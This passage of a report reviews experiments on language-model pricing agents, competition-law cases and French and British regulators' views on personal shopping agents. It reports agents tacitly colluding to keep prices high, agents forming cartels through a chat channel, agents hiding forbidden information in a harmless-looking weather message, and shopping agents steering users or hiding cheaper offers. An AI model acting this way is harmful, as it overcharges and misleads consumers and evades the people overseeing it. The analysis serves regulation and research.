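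Two of Keppo and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Fish and colleagues. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and prices barely changed (1.685 against 1.689). That instruction was vague, whereas a δ of 0 gives future profit no weight. Fish and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agents kept prices high against a Q-learning program, but that program had only 300 rounds to learn and was still choosing almost at random. Keppo and colleagues trained theirs in advance.

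The word "fragility" is harder to defend when the experiment is repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged that much, each would earn about 0.24, barely more than the competitive profit of 0.22. Unequal patience lowered the average price to 2.00, and unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Both prices are closer to the monopoly price, so the sellers would have earned more, even though customers paid less and Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion.

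### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well buy pricing tools built on different companies' models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) tested this in a market with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents used the companies' cheapest models, set to do as little reasoning as possible: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All received a shortened version of the profit prompt and could not communicate. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run.

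When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 nano sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, much as GPT-5-mini's had. GPT-5.2 priced closer to the monopoly level with its reasoning set to high, so the overpricing may be a weakness of small models or of models that reason little.

Mixing models did not generally lower profits. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than the participating models' single-model markets, because Gemini started and settled at the highest prices. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with one seller using each model had a significantly lower profit gain than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in any market.

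Gemini raised prices, but DeepSeek sellers earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini, which responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. As in the GPT-4 experiment, prices stayed high with little sign of punishment.

Keppo and colleagues had suggested that regulators encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm. Lee's results make this look less promising, probably because Keppo and colleagues mixed language models with Q-learning programs, while Lee mixed different language models. A Q-learning program picks prices from a table and cannot follow a language model's lead, but two language models can usually follow each other. Lee recounts a similar result from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which pairs of sellers using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose quantities instead of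 prices. Pairs using different models colluded about as much as pairs using the same one.

### How a seller connects the model to its prices

The same language model can compete or keep prices high depending on what data it receives and what kind of answer it must give. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues showed this in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), using a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The competitive price in that market is close to cost, and most of the standard learning programs they tested ended up near that price.

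They tried several models and prompts but concentrated on two set-ups. In the first, which Fish and colleagues had used, the agent sees the full history of both sellers' prices and names one price each round. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even in this market. In the second, the agent receives a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 rounds, gives a list of prices with a probability for each. The seller's software then draws prices from that list. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

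An agent that sees only a summary counts a high price that loses every customer as a failure and becomes less likely to set it again. An agent that sees the full history can detect that its rival is holding a high price and do the same. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that hiding one seller's prices from the other reduces the overcharge. An inspector who checks only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

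### What sellers could change

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (September 2026), Garra first repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but the average price with the undercutting prompt was below the competitive price. Because the design was the same, this difference from the GPT-4 results probably comes from the model. Garra then tested three remedies. The simplest, a warning in the prompt not to collude, lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices with the profit prompt close to that level. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect, but existing sellers are unlikely to arrange that themselves.

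Other studies of warnings have had conflicting results. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and two patient agents cut their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the unit cost of 1. In *Institutional AI*, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The sellers in that study could collude by dividing two products between them, which an agent may not recognise as the forbidden behaviour. A firm would probably not keep the instruction Keppo and colleagues used, because at a price of 1.04 each seller earns only about a tenth of the competitive profit.

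A seller could also choose a model that its rivals don't use. In *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, Cao and Hu (2026) offer a theory of two sellers who rely on the same model. They describe the model by its leaning towards high prices and by how closely its recommendations follow that leaning. When both sellers consult it, this leaning pushes both prices up at once, without any contact between the firms.

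How much this matters depends on which model the sellers share. Lee's Claude and Gemini markets behaved as the theory predicts for models with a strong leaning, and the DeepSeek markets much less so. A seller looking for the most profitable model in a mixed market would have picked DeepSeek, which did well by charging slightly less than the others. If all four sellers had picked it, their profit gain would have been only 24%.

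## What competition authorities have done and whether existing law suffices

The sellers in most of these experiments overcharged customers without communicating with each other, so cartel law probably does not cover them. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement, and parallel prices help to prove one only alongside other evidence, such as a secret meeting or a price rise that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone.

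Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibit concerted practices as well as agreements. In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as rivals knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. If one petrol station owner tells another next week's prices, that can be a concerted practice even if neither promises anything. But the owners are still allowed to read each other's signs and adapt their prices, so these laws do not cover pure tacit collusion.

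### Cartels that use software

Ezrachi and Stucke's Messenger scenario is the easiest for existing law to handle. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. It fined Trod £163,371 but did not fine GB eye, which had reported the cartel. Using software did not make the agreement lawful, and the CMA calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal".

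The law is less clear when pricing agents form the cartel themselves, as they did in the simulated market with a chat channel. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA says businesses are responsible for pricing decisions that AI shapes, so blaming the software is unlikely to work as a defence in Britain. Finding the agents' messages could be harder than assigning responsibility. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

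### Software suppliers as hubs

Suppose the two petrol stations buy pricing software from the same company. If the software recommends prices to each owner using only the prices on the other's sign, each has simply bought a tool. If it also uses each station's unpublished sales and margins to advise the other, the owners are exchanging secrets through the software company. This can be illegal under UK law even if the owners never explicitly agreed to coordinate.

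In the leading American case, the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords had supplied unpublished data that shaped the recommendations to all of them. The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, with no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' unpublished data when it recommends rents, to use such data to train its models only when it is at least a year old, and to change features that limited price cuts. The settlement does not establish whether the original product was illegal.

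In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests alleged that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had raised prices by using the same supplier's software. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected their claim in August 2025. By then the guests were arguing only that each hotel's software licence was itself an unlawful restraint. The court found that the licences left every hotel free to set its own prices. The guests did not allege that the software had passed confidential information between the hotels.

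California has since made such cases easier to bring under state law. AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. Firms may not use such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another firm into adopting the price the method recommends. Plaintiffs also no longer need to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action.

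In Europe the main precedent concerns Eturas, a booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared. Its administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a national court could presume collusion by agencies that knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it, but could not infer that they knew of it merely because it had been sent. In Britain, the CMA opened an investigation into hotels in March 2026 that raises the question of collusion through a shared service, but opening an investigation does not mean the CMA has found that anyone broke the law.

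These cases do not address sellers who separately ask the same language model for prices. Such sellers need not share any secrets, but in Cao and Hu's theory the model's tendency to recommend high prices affects them both. This looks closer to *Gibson* than to RealPage. AB 325 might cover the model if both sellers give it their rivals' prices, but a plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

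### High prices without an agreement

In the Predictable Agent and Digital Eye scenarios, firms may have no shared supplier and exchange no messages or promises. The CMA says it can respond by opening a market investigation, which does not require it to establish whether firms reached an understanding. It must find that a feature of the market harms competition before it can order changes.

Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against the British cement industry. After a two-year investigation, it concluded in 2014 that market conditions allowed the largest producers to coordinate. It ordered one of them to sell a plant, restricted the publication of recent production data, and banned general letters announcing price rises to all customers. Similar orders could slow automatic price matching or limit the data that pricing agents receive. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments,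 hiding one seller's past prices from the other reduced the overcharge, which gives some reason to expect that limiting data would work.

A market investigation does not lead to fines for past conduct or compensate customers, and few other authorities have the power to conduct one. The European Commission considered a similar power in 2020 but settled for narrower legislation on digital platforms. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court overturned its decision against makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted practices making prices easier to match. The court required evidence either of anticompetitive intent or that the firms had no legitimate business reason for the practices. A firm using a pricing agent could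 usually point to such a reason.

The CMA also screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion, pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels, and now offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive data through a shared algorithm. Rewards and leniency help with Messenger and Hub and Spoke cases, where somebody knows what happened, but do little about programs that learned to keep prices high without their owners noticing.

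### A ban on certain pricing algorithms

In 2018 Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that the law prohibit programs from using certain strategies, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. Courts look for communication between rivals because they cannot see the strategies in people's heads, but a program's strategy is in its code.

Researchers would first let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some pairs charged high prices and others competitive ones. They would then compare the trained programs to find properties common in the high-priced pairs and rare in the competitive ones, such as cutting prices sharply after a rival's cut. Finally, they would test whether banning those properties lowered prices without stopping programs from responding usefully to changes in cost or demand. An authority could check for a banned property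 by reading the program's code, or by feeding it made-up prices and recording the prices it sets in response.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, took the opposite view in a 2020 article, *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, arguing that the subject had received far more attention than its practical importance deserved. The law already prohibits firms from using an algorithm to carry out a collusive agreement. If there is no agreement, the question is whether tacit collusion should be legal, which lawyers were debating long before pricing software existed. His argument is strongest on fairness, because a shopkeeper who may lawfully match the price across the road should not break the law by using software to do so.

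The experiments complicate both positions. Calvano and colleagues' programs would fail a test for whether sellers punish price cuts, but programs of the same kind also cut their prices after a rival's price rise, so a defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether the reply to a price cut was a punishment. GPT-4 sellers might pass the test while overcharging, because they hardly reacted to a rival's lower price. Given Bichler and colleagues' results, an inspector would also have to test the data and software around the model, and the findings might no longer hold if the seller then changed one sentence in the prompt.

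The CMA advises firms that an ordinary audit may not be enough for pricing tools built on language models. It suggests that they test how prices change with the wording of the prompt and add explicit instructions not to collude. This is sensible advice, though such instructions have had mixed results in experiments.

Schrepel's argument also faces a problem of proof, because it assumes that authorities can tell an agreement from independent conduct. Researchers studying German petrol stations could not tell from price records how the stations' software worked. An authority with legal powers could demand the code and contracts, but it would first need a reason to investigate. For now, a general ban on types of algorithm seems premature, because nobody has a reliable test for them. Market investigations partly avoid this difficulty because they can address harmful market conditions without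 determining each program's strategy.

### Personal AI agents on sale in 2026

Ezrachi and Stucke also warned about products that hardly existed at the time. By late 2026 consumers could use personal AI agents from two of the largest AI companies, Meta's Muse (which had launched by 9 September) and OpenAI's Dots. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, compare such agents with estate agents and insurance brokers, who act for other people on incomplete information and may unintentionally depart from what their clients want.

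The most detailed official study so far came slightly too early to examine either product. In *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. That figure includes ordinary chatbots and does not measure purchases. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France, and fewer than 5% of visits to French online shops came from AI agents. Some in the industry expect that share to reach 20 to 25% by 2030.

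The 84% figure partly supports the prediction that a few companies would control the digital butler. But two of the three companies are newcomers that were not among the platforms Ezrachi and Stucke worried about in 2016. According to the press report behind the figure, ChatGPT had also lost its majority for the first time, so the market does not look closed. Amazon fits the original warning more closely because it runs both the shop and a shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which reached France in late May.

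### The French experiment with ChatGPT and Gemini

From 20 to 30 May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 350 questions from imaginary shoppers about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. It added 200 follow-up questions about electronics and household appliances, asking for specific offers and prices from French retailers. Both systems had to search the web, and the researchers recorded the sites each system used.

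| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches per product question | About 4 | 2.8 |
| Web searches per follow-up on price | About 4 | More than 6 |
| Most-used site, product questions | Reddit (306 of 350) | YouTube (68 of 350) |
| Most-used site, follow-ups on price | Reddit (171 of 200) | Idealo, a price-comparison site (174 of 200) |
| Different sites cited for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
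| Different sites cited for 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

The Autorité de la concurrence puts Reddit's share of ChatGPT's price follow-ups at 49%, but the correct share is about 86%. The Autorité apparently divided by the 350 product questions instead of the 200 follow-ups.

Ezrachi and Stucke expected people with digital butlers to stop using comparison sites. In this experiment, Gemini visited a comparison site on the shopper's behalf nearly nine times out of ten, which is closer to what Gal and Elkin-Koren hoped for. ChatGPT used Idealo for only 32 of the 200 price questions. It cited Reddit twice across the 350 product questions, so a shopper would rarely have known where much of the background came from. Gemini used YouTube, which Google owns, more than twice as often as ChatGPT. That could be favouritism, or it could be because YouTube has many product reviews, and the experiment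 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers did not check whether either system had missed a cheaper offer. They used the developers' interface, which may behave differently from the consumer apps, and the imaginary shoppers had no personal history that a platform could exploit. The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant. The most serious 2016 predictions, that a butler would hide better offers and help sellers charge each person as much as possible, therefore remain untested.

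### How an agent might steer its user

An AI agent typically shows a handful of offers, while a search engine lists ten links, so being left out hurts a seller more. Online shops told the Autorité de la concurrence that they did not understand how agents choose what to show. Some feared that small sellers unable to negotiate deals with the developers would become invisible.

Advertising gives developers another motive to steer users. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, while Perplexity abandoned its own tests for fear of losing users' trust and Anthropic promised to keep its assistant Claude free of advertisements. OpenAI and another developer told the French authority that advertisements cannot affect answers because separate systems produce them. The authority did not obtain the same assurance about commercial partnerships, which may be harder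 for users to recognise than labelled advertisements because a partner's product can look like ordinary advice.

Automatic reordering could make one biased recommendation last for years. Suppose an agent picks a partner's coffee at £9 and reorders it every month. If an equally good brand falls to £7, the user overpays by £24 a year unless the agent compares prices again. The French authority also expects users to find it hard to leave an agent that they have corrected, connected to their accounts and taught their preferences. Stucke and Ezrachi predicted this lock-in, but the authority does not measure it and notes that many people use several agents.

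Online retailers suggested that buyers' and sellers' agents might collude with one another. In July the authority considered this too remote, because personal agents could not yet negotiate or act independently enough. The authority may need to revisit that judgement as agents handle more of the purchasing process.

Its six recommendations rely mostly on existing law. Authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agents, check that users can really choose an agent other than the default, and examine what influences an agent's recommendations. Developers should let users move their data to another agent, and no dominant firm should control the technical standards that agents use to buy things. If new measures prove necessary, the authority prefers to start with guidelines and wants any legislation to come from the EU.

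### British consumer law and the "faithful servant"

The CMA raises much the same concern, that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It also warns that users may be unable to take an agent's memory of their preferences to a competitor. Its paper relies more on consumer law than the French opinion does. An agent that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break that law, and the CMA does not have to prove that the agent's supplier dominates a market.

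This would probably help Anna, whose butler hid a £150 vacuum cleaner and sold her one for £189. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide such cases without first going to court, and it can order redress and fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But Anna did not know about the cheaper offer, so she is unlikely to complain. The CMA would need records of what the butler found and left out, or would have to make its own test purchases.

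The CMA and the UK's financial, data-protection and communications regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October, the DRCF members explained in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they would work together as use of the agents grows. In a letter of 16 November, they told ministers what they expected of firms launching these products (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". This suggests that the regulators were still relying partly on companies to come forward.

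### What the EU's Digital Markets Act can reach

The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance, so the European Commission does not have to prove an abuse each time. It applies to firms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and to specific services they run, such as a search engine or an operating system. Virtual assistants are among the services the Commission can designate. A firm normally qualifies if it is large enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

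The Commission had not designated any AI service under the Digital Markets Act by 17 July 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. ChatGPT's designation in August was under the Digital Services Act, which deals mainly with illegal content, risks to users and transparency. That designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act.

If the Commission designated Anna's butler, the platform would have to rank products on fair and non-discriminatory terms and could not place its own above similar ones from other sellers. It would also have to let Anna take her data elsewhere. The Act would not prohibit a seller from charging her more than other customers. The Commission pointed out in April 2026 that some duties already apply to AI features inside designated services, without a new designation.

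Ordinary competition law can also protect rival assistants. The Autorité de la concurrence's press release *AI agents* cites the European Commission's interim measures against Meta, which aimed to restore competing assistants' free access to WhatsApp. These measures help rival assistants reach users, but they do not stop an assistant from steering the users who choose it.

### Stronger rules now, or later?

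The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, called for stronger rules in November 2026. US senator Mark Warner made a more specific proposal in June. *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, from CBS News, reports that he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that they act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests before their own. This duty would directly address Anna's problem. It would apply to small suppliers as well as dominant ones, and would cover partnerships that do not look like advertising. Regulators would still have to decide whether a poor recommendation was disloyal or merely mistaken.

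The argument for acting early is largely that the big technology companies already have users. Google can place an agent in Android and Meta can place one in WhatsApp, so neither has to build an audience from nothing, as the first online platforms did. Loosemore similarly argues that waiting would let the big technology companies set the rules for how agents use British public services.

Most respondents to the French consultation preferred to keep the legal framework stable. They argued that plenty of law already applies, that some of it, including the EU's AI Act, is not yet fully in effect, and that new legislation takes too long for such a fast-moving technology. Some of them had an obvious interest in avoiding new duties, but their concern about timing is reasonable. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of May 2026 might have fitted Muse badly by September. Comparison sites and search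 engines had already come between shops and their customers, yet about 48% of visits to French online shops in early 2024 were still direct.

Authorities can more easily justify delaying legislation than delaying tests. They could repeat the French experiment with the consumer versions of Muse and Dots, using accounts with different shopping histories, and compare each recommendation with the cheapest equivalent offer. They can make test purchases without a new law, and the results would show whether agents steer their users as Ezrachi and Stucke feared.
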